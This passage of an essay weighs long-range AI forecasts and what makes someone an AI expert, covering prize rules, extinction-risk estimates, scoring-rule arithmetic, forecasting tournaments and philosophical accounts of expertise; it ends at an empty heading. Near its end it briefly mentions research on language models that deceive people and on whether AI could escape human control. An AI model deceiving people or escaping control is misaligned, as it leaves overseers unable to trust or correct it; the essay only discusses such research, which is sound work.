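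Clay's rules for awarding a prize are stricter. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Clay has said that mathematicians must also understand a proof, even if a computer has checked it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Under these rules, Clay can't award a prize for either solution before late 2028. Clay took seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved earlier, and a delay that long for the Riemann hypothesis would push the award past the 2030 deadline.

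LEAP's criteria mention a report of a solution, not a prize, so the Forecasting Research Institute could answer "yes" much sooner. But forecasters had to guess how the institute would interpret the criteria. Mayland gave only 2 percent for 2027 because he had found the two-year rule and thought a "yes" by then was nearly impossible. His forecast is therefore weak evidence of what he expected AI to do.

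### How much one surprise proves

If we set the rules aside and count the 2027 event as having happened, a rival who had said 50 percent gave it five times the median expert's probability, so the result favours the rival over the panel by five to one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide to AI should now give the rival a five in six chance, or 83 percent, of being the better one. Someone who had favoured the panel by 20 to 1 should still favour it by 4 to 1.

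The second solution doesn't raise the ratio to 25 to 1, because the forecasts were about whether AI would solve at least one problem, and the first solution settled that. About a tenth of the experts had given 44.5 percent or more for 2027, so we could have found a rival to praise whatever happened. Some of them may give high probabilities to every possible advance in AI, so a fair test would also count the advances that did not happen.

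If the official answer for 2027 is "no", the score will instead favour the panel by 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), even though AI solved two problems. A Brier score for this question therefore combines skill at predicting mathematics with skill at predicting how an institute will apply its rules.

### Forecasts of extinction

The XPT's participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. Participants debated for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

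Accuracy on the short-run questions did not help settle the disagreement about long-term risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of that risk. It found no significant relationship, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that no such method would work, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to similar past cases, to a trusted theory, or to a record of good forecasts. Forecasters of asteroid impacts can combine the first two, since astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI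 extinction has no suitable past cases and no such theory, which leaves only the forecaster's record.

They see three obstacles to using a forecaster's track record. First, the events in the record are too unlike human extinction from AI. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it. Second, extinction may be very rare, and overestimating the probability of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. Third, the outcome will come too late to score, or nobody will be left to score it.

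### Exposing a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

To support the point about rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always states them, but G never goes below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

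Let *p* be the true probability and ε be G's minimum forecast, here 0.01. F and G differ only when *p* is below ε, and G's expected Brier score is then worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, F leads by ε³/3 per question on the Brier score and by about ε²/4 on the logarithmic score.

These leads are tiny compared with the luck in each score. For F to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead, F's expected total lead must be at least 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their totals. This takes about 2.7 × V ÷ L² questions, where L is the expected lead per question, V is the variance of the difference per question, and 2.7 is the square of 1.645.

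If F and G answer different questions, V is twice the variance of a single forecaster's score. That variance is 1/4 for the logarithmic score and 7/180 for the Brier score. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99 percent of them, so nearly all the luck cancels out. V then falls to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score.

| | Logarithmic | Brier |
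|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| V, different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions needed | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| V, same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed | 110,000 | 80,000 |

When the two forecasters answer different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they worked out only how the answer grows as ε shrinks (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and left out the constants. Asking both forecasters the same questions, as any tournament can, makes a larger difference. The figures for that case are approximate because, in 100,000 questions, only about five of the events with a true probability below 1 percent would happen.

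Even 80,000 questions is hundreds of times more than the XPT had. But most of them are wasted, since only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent. A tournament with only questions below 1 percent would need about 1,100 of them with the logarithmic score or 800 with the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor introduce the problem by contrasting a probability of 1 percent with one in a million, a difference that is even easier to test. Suppose 300 independent events each have a true probability of one in a million, as F forecasts, while G gives each 1 percent. The chance that none of them happens would be only 5 percent if G were right (0.99³⁰⁰), but almost 100 percent if F were right. So when none happens, the evidence favours F by about 20 to 1.

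Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic overestimation of rare events undetectable. A few hundred well-chosen questions about such events could expose a forecaster who greatly exaggerates the probability of all of them. But nobody can assemble a few hundred questions about events that resemble AI extinction, and a person who is well calibrated on dam failures and coups might still exaggerate this one risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends much more on the lack of similar cases than on the rarity of the event.

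They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is too low much more heavily than one that is too high. For example, a forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.37 percent, which is nearly four times the middle value. But 0.37 percent is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so this incentive doesn't cause an error. Both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress on the questions that could be checked, though fast progress does not by itself make extinction likely.

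### The case for giving numbers anyway

Defenders of such forecasts reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still express opinions about the risk, but in vaguer words. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and two readers may interpret the word very differently.

Numbers also let people check whether a person's opinions are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down a national power grid at 1 percent. If the attack happens, the sceptic can't consistently raise the risk of extinction above one in ten thousand, because anything higher, multiplied by 1 percent, would exceed the original one in a million. A sceptic who expects to raise it further after such an attack should start with a higher estimate.

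Defenders add that changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But the crowd could react to troop movements, and people could soon see from the outcome that the forecast had moved in the right direction. For human extinction from AI, people disagree about which events should raise the estimate.

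Another part of the reply is that someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust about where it will lead. This is reasonable, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of it. They think success in forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future success at the same task, but they object to forecasts of extinction, particularly when governments rely on them. So far, the XPT doesn't support extending the inference to extinction, because its more and less accurate participants had similar views about it.

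### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so the XPT used *reciprocal scoring* for its long-run questions, rewarding participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. This can encourage honest work if thinking carefully about the question is the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

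The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions in the case of AI extinction. There is little evidence for extra effort to uncover, and since the XPT published its medians, forecasters have been able to use those as their guesses. A participant who believed the risk was 10 percent but expected the other experts to stay near 3 percent would be rewarded for answering 3 percent. If everyone reasoned like this, the estimates would converge without becoming more accurate.

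LEAP did not use reciprocal scoring in its first three surveys but lists it as an option for later ones. Even without reciprocal scoring, some of its questions are about opinion. In the first survey, panelists forecast what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A person could do well on this question by knowing the other panelists.

### Which kind of judgment the record is about

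A forecaster's reliability is always relative to some kind of judgment, and every judgment belongs to many kinds at once. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It first arose as an objection to the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because the same process can look reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly one describes it.

Take the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent for AI extinction by 2100. Each of these descriptions is true of it:

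| The estimate is a superforecaster's judgment about | Record for judgments of that kind |
|---|---|
| the future | In geopolitics, accuracy that lasted for several years |
| threats to humanity and new technology | About as accurate as domain experts up to 2025, and no better than simple formulas |
| AI | An average of 9.7 percent given to the four results that happened |
| human extinction | None |

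The broadest description gives the best record, but most of that record comes from questions about governments and wars. The narrowest description is certainly relevant but has no record. We can't tell from the scores alone which row to use.

One sensible approach is to group judgments together only if people who are accurate about some of them tend to be accurate about the rest. Researchers can test this where outcomes are known. Geopolitical questions pass the test, since people who forecast them well one year continued to do well. There is less evidence for AI questions, and some of it conflicts with this pattern. LEAP's organisers had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public, and the less accurate ones tended to expect faster progress on several questions, including the Millennium Prize question. The correlations were weak, but the people with worse records were closer to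 what happened on that question.

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent. The institute can use the 2030 results to test whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 were also most accurate over eight years. If they were, a good three-year record would be stronger evidence of skill at forecasting AI over eight years. Forecasts for 2100 cover a period almost ten times as long as that.

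## Expertise as a skill acquired through practice

Passengers trust a newly qualified airline pilot who has hardly any record, because they know that pilots train for years under instructors. Several philosophers and psychologists hold that experts in general perform well because of a certain kind of practice. If they are right, then when someone makes claims about AI in 2100, we can ask what that person has practised, even though nobody can score the claims yet.

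### What counts as the right practice

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described five stages in learning a skill. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, summarise them as follows:

1. Novices follow explicit rules about things they can recognise without experience, as when a new nurse works through a checklist.
2. Advanced beginners also notice patterns they have met before, such as the sound of an engine under strain.
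3. Competent performers choose a plan that tells them what to attend to and what to ignore, and they become more emotionally involved in the result.
4. Proficient performers see at once what matters in a situation but still deliberate about what to do.
5. Experts in a familiar situation also see what to do, and they act without deliberating.

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson thought that experience alone does not produce experts, since people can drive for thirty years without getting better at it. He thought expertise requires *deliberate practice*, effortful exercises designed to improve one part of a person's performance, with feedback on each attempt. A forecaster might practise by writing down a probability, checking the outcome, working out what went wrong and trying a different method on the next question. Watson explains on The Brains Blog that Ericsson applied this even to highly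 cognitive fields, where he thought experts gain their knowledge only by training to perform.

The philosopher Matt Stichter also treats expertise as skill, including expertise in making judgments. In his later work he describes learning a skill as self-regulation, in which people set goals, monitor their progress and correct their mistakes.

In *Expertise: A Philosophical Introduction*, Watson defines an expert as someone who is highly competent in a domain, became competent through rigorous training, and can demonstrate that competence now. The training may develop fast, automatic thinking or slow, deliberate thinking, so a chess player and a historian can both qualify. Copernicus and Newton can qualify too, because Watson doesn't require experts to have a minimum number of true beliefs. Denny, a ski instructor who memorised 10,000 answers about physiology, doesn't qualify because he can't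 adapt what he knows to a new problem. The sociologist Harry Collins objects that accounts like these leave out the community in which people learn a skill.

### Whether experts follow rules and can explain themselves

The Dreyfuses see rules as mainly for beginners. The psychologist Fernand Gobet thinks they badly underestimate how much experts analyse. He believes chess masters recognise thousands of stored patterns and use them to decide which moves to analyse further. The philosopher Barbara Montero likewise argues that conscious thought is common in expert action.

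Rousse, who has defended the model with Stuart Dreyfus, replies that experts return to deliberate effort when they want to keep improving. This brings the model closer to Ericsson's theory of how people train, but it is a weaker reply to Gobet, whose claim is about what experts do while they perform.

The accounts also differ on whether experts must be able to explain their judgments. Stichter has argued that experts don't need to be able to state the principles behind what they do. Rousse and Scapini think that good coaches and teachers can put much of their judgment into words, but that no explanation captures all the intuition behind it. Watson's definition doesn't require an explanation, though people who think slowly and deliberately can usually give reasons for their judgments.

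A chess player hardly needs to be able to explain a move, because anyone can see who wins, but explanation matters more in forecasting the future of AI. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and can't say why, a listener has neither a result nor an argument to check.

### How much feedback forecasters get

All these accounts depend on people doing similar tasks many times and finding out how they did. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations where experts judge well, such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, with others where they judge badly, such as stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Experts tended to do well when their tasks were repetitive and predictable, gave them feedback, could be broken into parts, and concerned physical things more than human behaviour. Long-range AI forecasting has almost none of these features.

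A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets each result within a day or so, and about 14,600 results in a 40-year career. Someone who makes ten-year AI forecasts, waiting for each result and changing their method before trying again, gets four results in the same time.

Four results are too few to reveal even a large error. If a forecaster gives four events a 90 percent chance when the true chance of each is 70 percent, all four will still happen about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and the forecaster will see no sign of overconfidence. A weather forecaster who made the same mistake on 100 days would see rain on about 70 of them and would almost certainly notice the error.

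Someone forecasting AI could make 100 ten-year forecasts in 2026, but all the results would arrive together in 2036, and many would depend on the same few developments. Making new forecasts every year would help less than it seems, because the forecaster would make those from 2027 to 2035 before learning what the 2026 forecasts got wrong.

People who forecast transformative AI must therefore have learned their skill on something else. They could have practised forecasting in general, or forecasting AI over short periods.

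### What the Good Judgment Project found

The best evidence on general forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project won a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which participants answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

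The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The first superforecasters were the 60 best forecasters of the first year, the top 2 percent, whom the researchers put in five elite teams for the second year.

The table gives second-year results for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

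| Group | Forecasts made in a question's first week | In its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Teams and training both improved accuracy overall, though in the second year training did little for people who were already in teams. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, found that the superforecasters did much better than everyone else and kept their lead for two years running. If they had simply been lucky in the first year, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers et al. describe them as partly discovered and partly created, but the design can't show how large each part was, because the researchers selected these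 people and gave them excellent teammates at the same time.

Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the poor judges, but people in the project became good at similar questions once someone scored all their answers, which is important support for a skill-based account. It is less clear that practice made them better. A 45-minute lesson is far from the kind of practice Ericsson had in mind, and since it consisted of rules anyone can write down, its success fits Gobet's view of skill better than the Dreyfuses'. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice, but that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

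The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for longer than 418. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Even within these limits, forecasts made earlier were much less accurate. Superforecasters in a question's first week were only about as accurate as untrained people working alone in its last week.

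### Practising on next year's AI

Short-range AI forecasts give much faster feedback than ten-year ones. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too low. The feedback was not very clear, since METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

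The writer Benjamin Todd gives an example of learning from such results. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he gave too much weight to the chance that a recent acceleration would fade. He also says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. This is how deliberate practice should work, though he graded his own forecasts, and only a handful of them.

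Other forecasters had to correct in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Such feedback can correct a scenario's speed, but it can't show whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence as quickly as the scenario describes, because that step has not happened.

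### Whether the skill carries over to decades

The case for transfer is that good forecasting habits apply to many kinds of questions. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did well on questions about many countries and subjects. Looking for reference classes and avoiding overconfidence should also help with a question about 2060.

But general forecasting skill has transferred poorly even to short-range questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters matched domain experts across all the short-run questions in the XPT, but in Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. He reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave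 only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think AI is an exception. These misses, like those in the XPT, are also not independent of one another.

Working on AI for a long time does not replace practice at forecasting it. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of that importance. AI solved one less than two years later. These researchers had practised building and testing models, but few had received regular feedback on predictions.

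Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. One way this can happen is that an error too small to notice on short-term questions becomes large over a long period. Suppose a major change has a 2 percent chance of happening in any three months, and a forecaster puts it at 0.5 percent. On three-month questions, this error adds an average of only 0.0002 to the forecaster's Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 1). Over 25 years, or 100 such periods, the true chance is 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but the forecaster's figure implies 39 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

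The forecaster has practised and learned from feedback, but the error that matters most over 25 years has little effect on three-month results. General forecasting practice may well make someone's long-range estimates more consistent and less overconfident, and practice on AI may stop them from underestimating the current trend. But neither gives much feedback on how likely the trend is to break, or on what happens if it continues for decades.

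### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on the same questions as skilled human forecasters, known as superforecasters. Some are dataset questions about figures such as share prices, and others are market questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute had also last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to adjust for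 differences in question difficulty.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already criticised this design in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed out that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass the human benchmark by chance. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

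*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem with the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price along with each question. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, had demonstrably beaten that price. Anyone could therefore have done about as well by copying it, much as Max can answer any mathematical question by asking his friend.

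Metaculus puts the same questions to its professional forecasters, or Pros, and to AI bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the Pros had led by 20 points. Roughly, a 20-point lead means that the bots assigned 18 percent less probability than the Pros to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead means 0.3 percent less.

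The results conflict on whether AI systems or people are ahead. An AI system outranked the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's market questions, while four of the ten Pros outranked every individual bot in Wilson's comparison. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the Cup to an exhibition match rather than a strict head-to-head test, although he works with a company that makes one of the systems. Wilson's comparison is the fairest of the three because both sides answered the same questions at about the same time. It suggests that the best AI systems and the best people are now about level on questions that resolve within months.

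Whether that makes the systems experts depends on what counts as practice. Developers can train a model on thousands of past questions and correct it after each one, which gives it more feedback than any person could get. That looks like rigorous training in Watson's sense. The Dreyfuses would probably disagree, because in their account a learner becomes competent partly by caring how things turn out.

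De Neufville's explanation of the systems' success is also hard to reconcile with the Dreyfuses' view. He used to think forecasting depended heavily on judgment acquired by living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgment as a shortcut because they lack time for a full analysis, and that AI systems can do that analysis instead. If he is right, explicit reasoning on these questions can replace much of the intuition that the Dreyfuses consider the mark of an expert.

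If a person and a machine gave equally accurate forecasts on the same kind of question, it would be odd to trust only the one that had practised. Practice seems to be a cause and a sign of competence more than a part of competence itself. It matters most as a sign when there are no results to check, as with forecasts for 2100, and AI systems are not obviously better placed than people to make those forecasts. Alexander reports that AI systems also underestimated AI progress, and that in tests about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

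AI systems might one day get forecasting practice that people can't. Developers could train a model only on texts written before 1990, ask it about the following 30 years and score its answers the same day. They would have to keep out all later information, which is hard. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a test on past questions in which leaks affected 1.65 percent of the search results. Developers would also have only one history to train on, and it doesn't yet include the creation of a superintelligence.

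## Expertise as reputation, service or contribution to research

A person could have true beliefs and trained skill without anyone else knowing, but other accounts define experts by their relation to other people. On a *reputational* account, an expert is someone whom a community recognises as one. On a *service* account, an expert can help people with problems they could not solve on their own. On a *research* account, an expert can advance a field. These accounts are easy to confuse because a leading chemist or surgeon usually fits all three, whereas people who talk about the future of AI often fit only one or two.

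### Being recognised as an expert

Stichter, who treats expertise as a skill, also thinks it depends on recognition. When someone declares "I'm an expert", Stichter writes, we can always reply "Only if we say you are". Quast (2016) quotes this remark in *Expertise: A Practical Explication*, along with Neil Agnew and colleagues' minimum standard that at least one reasonably large group of people consider the person an expert.

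Goldman rejects the view that expertise is reputation, using two counterexamples. A newcomer to a town may be able to solve problems that nobody else there can solve, though no one knows it yet, so an expert doesn't need a reputation. Someone else may have gained a reputation illegitimately, without having the ability, so a reputation isn't enough. In AI, the newcomer could be an engineer who has spent years at a secretive company and published nothing. The person with the undeserved reputation could be a commentator who is famous for predictions that a friend supplied.

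Quast thinks Goldman dismisses reputation too quickly. Goldman assumes that people who call someone an expert must believe that person is competent, but sometimes they are only assigning a role. We call equity analysts experts on future share prices, although their predictions usually fail. In another of Quast's examples, friends playing a quiz hand their host the last stack of question cards and declare him their ornithology expert for the evening.

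Goldman answers cases like the equity analysts by saying that a speaker can call someone an expert while speaking from the point of view of people who trust that person, much as an atheist can call a building "the house of God". This seems right about many uses of the word. But the analysts are a useful warning for AI, because newspapers and investors want a date for AGI and will find someone to supply one whether or not anyone can predict it well.

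### Helping people with problems they can't solve

In 2018 Goldman proposed a service definition, which he called CAP:

- CAP: Someone is an expert on a domain if and only if that person has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out a variety of tasks in the domain that they could not manage on their own. The expert can do this by passing on distinctive knowledge or skills.

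CAP requires only a capacity, so an expert who keeps everything secret is still an expert. Goldman offered the definitions based on true beliefs to explain what gives people this capacity.

Quast starts further back, by asking why people need the concept of an expert at all. The method comes from the philosopher Edward Craig, who began with basic facts about human life, guessed what need a concept meets, and then worked out what the concept must be like to meet it. People want many things and have little time and limited skill. They therefore rely on each other, and they need a way to mark out those who are worth relying on. On this account, the purpose of experts is to help other people get what they need accurately and with less effort. Quast derives several conditions from this purpose. An expert must:

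- be more competent than the people in a relevant comparison group;
- be competent enough to help clients reliably;
- find it relatively easy to do things that the comparison group finds difficult;
- have a particular responsibility for doing them.

The last condition adds the most to CAP. Responsible experts can explain what they did when asked, meet a standard of care, and accept blame if they fail. They must also do the work often enough, since people stop treating someone who never helps anyone as an expert. Quast thinks computer systems are experts only in a non-standard sense, because nobody can credit them with their results. On this view, the AI systems that now forecast about as well as the best people would not be experts in the full sense, however accurate they became.

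Quast also treats expertise as relative to a client and a set of tasks, so a person can be an expert for one group and not for another. Decision makers also use experts to shift responsibility to them. For example, a minister who cites a panel's low estimate of AI risk may want an excuse as much as information about the risk.

Lackey views experts as advisers rather than authorities. If laypeople set aside their own reasons whenever an expert speaks, as they would with an authority, they can't notice when the expert says something outrageous. An authority would only need to be right, but an adviser also needs to explain their advice so that listeners can weigh it. Explanations matter more for AI than for medicine, where patients who don't follow the explanation can still look at how earlier patients fared.

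### Advancing a field

Croce objects that the service view makes it too easy to be an expert. Loren, a grandmother with a vague idea of how fish breathe, explains it to her grandson, who has none. A friend, Yaos, passes on what she has just learned in a beginners' Portuguese course. Both help someone with a problem that person could not solve alone, but neither is an expert. Quast could reply that explaining how fish breathe is not difficult for most adults. That reply works only if most adults are the right comparison group, and the grandson would choose a different one.

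Croce prefers a research definition, adapted from Goldman's earlier work and labelled RO-CAP:

- RO-CAP: Someone is an expert on a domain if and only if that person has the capacity to contribute to its epistemic progress. The expert can do this by offering true answers to the questions under dispute in the domain.

Two of Croce's examples show the difference. Skyler, an excellent chemist who presents her results at an international conference, is an expert on either view. Emma, the textbook reader in the faith healer's community, can help her neighbours but can't advance medicine, so she is an expert only on the service view. Shyler, a chemist in a third example, makes important discoveries but avoids people and can't teach. Croce thinks her discoveries are enough to make her an expert, and concludes that helping laypeople is not part of expertise.

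RO-CAP also requires more of an expert than knowing a field well. Croce describes a distinguished scholar who keeps her memory after a car accident but can no longer do research or take in new information. She still understands her field far better than most people, but she isn't an expert under RO-CAP because she can't advance it. The same is true of people who understand a field but lack the curiosity to ask good questions about it or the perseverance to finish a project. It is odd to deny that the scholar is an expert on the day after her accident, when she could still answer nearly any question a student might ask, so RO-CAP may be a better definition of a good researcher than of an expert.

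The philosopher Duygu Uygun Tunç questions whether scientific expertise lies within one person. Scientists now form many of their judgments with the help of complex instruments and of colleagues whose work they can't fully check. Uygun Tunç therefore treats a scientific expert as a reliable informant who may owe some of that reliability to these instruments and colleagues. This may make it harder to say why Max, who gets all his mathematics from his friend Andrew, isn't an expert too. One plausible reason is that Max can only repeat what Andrew tells him, while scientists help to check and correct what they rely on.

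Expertise in AI depends unusually heavily on access. Someone who studies the largest models needs expensive computers and a company's permission to examine the models. A researcher who leaves the company keeps what they have learned but may be unable to investigate new questions.

### A company leader, a safety researcher and a writer

Three hypothetical people speak in public about the risks of advanced AI. The first leads an AI company, stopped doing research ten years ago, and reads unpublished test results every week. The second has written 40 papers on detecting deception in language models, but explains this work badly and is unknown outside the field. The third is a writer who has never done research but explains the debate accurately and clearly to a large audience.

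| Account | Company leader | Safety researcher | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation with the public | Expert | Not an expert | Expert |
| Reputation with safety researchers | Doubtful | Expert | Doubtful |
| CAP | Expert | Expert, if helping colleagues is enough | Expert |
| Quast's service account | Expert for the company's board | Expert for other researchers | Expert for readers |
| RO-CAP | Not an expert | Expert, if the papers advance the field | Not an expert |

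The leader qualifies as an expert under CAP because the leader's unpublished results would help outsiders answer questions they can't answer now. But CAP doesn't require the leader to share those results or be honest about them. Quast's condition of responsibility fits better. The leader answers to the board and investors for judgments about the company's models, but has no similar duty to a television audience. A legal duty to report test results to a regulator would change that, and could make the leader an expert for the public even if the leader learned nothing new.

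Uygun Tunç's account raises a different doubt about the leader, whose knowledge comes from hundreds of employees and their experiments. If the leader can tell when a team's results are wrong, we can reasonably treat the leader as part of a reliable group. A leader who only repeats a weekly summary is more like Max.

The accounts differ most on the writer. A legislator who has to vote on safety testing next month and doesn't understand why specialists disagree may get more help from the writer than from either of the others. On Lackey's view, the writer could be an excellent adviser because the writer would give the legislator reasons to weigh. Under RO-CAP, this help doesn't count towards the writer's expertise. But if the legislator asks whether a particular test can detect deception, and nobody has published an answer, the writer can only find someone else to ask.

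None of these verdicts shows who is most likely to be right about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That includes CAP's, although helping someone solve a problem normally means giving them the right answer. A legislator usually needs to decide what to do, and good advice can improve that decision even when nobody can predict the outcome. On the service view, there can therefore be experts on decisions about AI in 2100 even if there are no experts on what AI will be like by then.

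### Progress without settled answers

RO-CAP is hard to apply to the safety researcher because it defines progress by true answers to disputed questions. Chemists can often check Shyler's answer by repeating an experiment. No experiment can yet show whether very capable AI systems will escape human control, so nobody can say which of the 40 papers brought the field closer to the truth on that question.

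The field's own members could instead decide what counts as progress, through peer review and citations. In practice, this would turn the research view into a view about reputation among researchers. It would also credit a field with progress even if all its members were mistaken. Phrenologists, the followers of Gall, for example, had journals and learned societies and argued with each other about details.

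A field can progress without settling its central questions. Researchers can draw a useful distinction, such as that between a model that gives a false answer out of ignorance and one that gives it to mislead, and then test whether existing models do the second. They can also refute a bad argument, which shows that its conclusion needs other support. Mathematicians proved many partial results about the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved in November 2026, and few people would say that they were not experts on it until then.

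This reply seems right as far as it goes. It also fits Croce's own idea of understanding, which includes seeing how the parts of a subject are connected and which matter. Refuting an argument improves that understanding even if the main question stays open.

Partial progress doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of the main question. Suppose a researcher thinks that at most one of three known methods will keep very capable systems under control. She gives each method a 20 percent chance of working, which leaves a 40 percent chance that none will. An experiment then rules out one method. The other two rise to 25 percent each (0.2 ÷ 0.8), and the chance that none will work rises to 50 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The researcher has made progress and knows something that other people don't, but her confidence that a known method will work has fallen from 60 percent to 50 percent, so she is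 less certain of the answer than she was before.

The value of distinctions and experiments can also depend on the answer to the main question. A careful classification of how today's models deceive people will be very useful if later systems deceive people in the same ways, but it may turn out to be of little use if they work differently. The mathematicians had less of this problem, because a partial result stays true once it is proved. The amended research view explains well why the safety researcher can be an expert on the arguments and experiments so far. It doesn't follow that the researcher's estimate of the risk by 2100 deserves more weight than anyone else's.

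### How panels choose their experts

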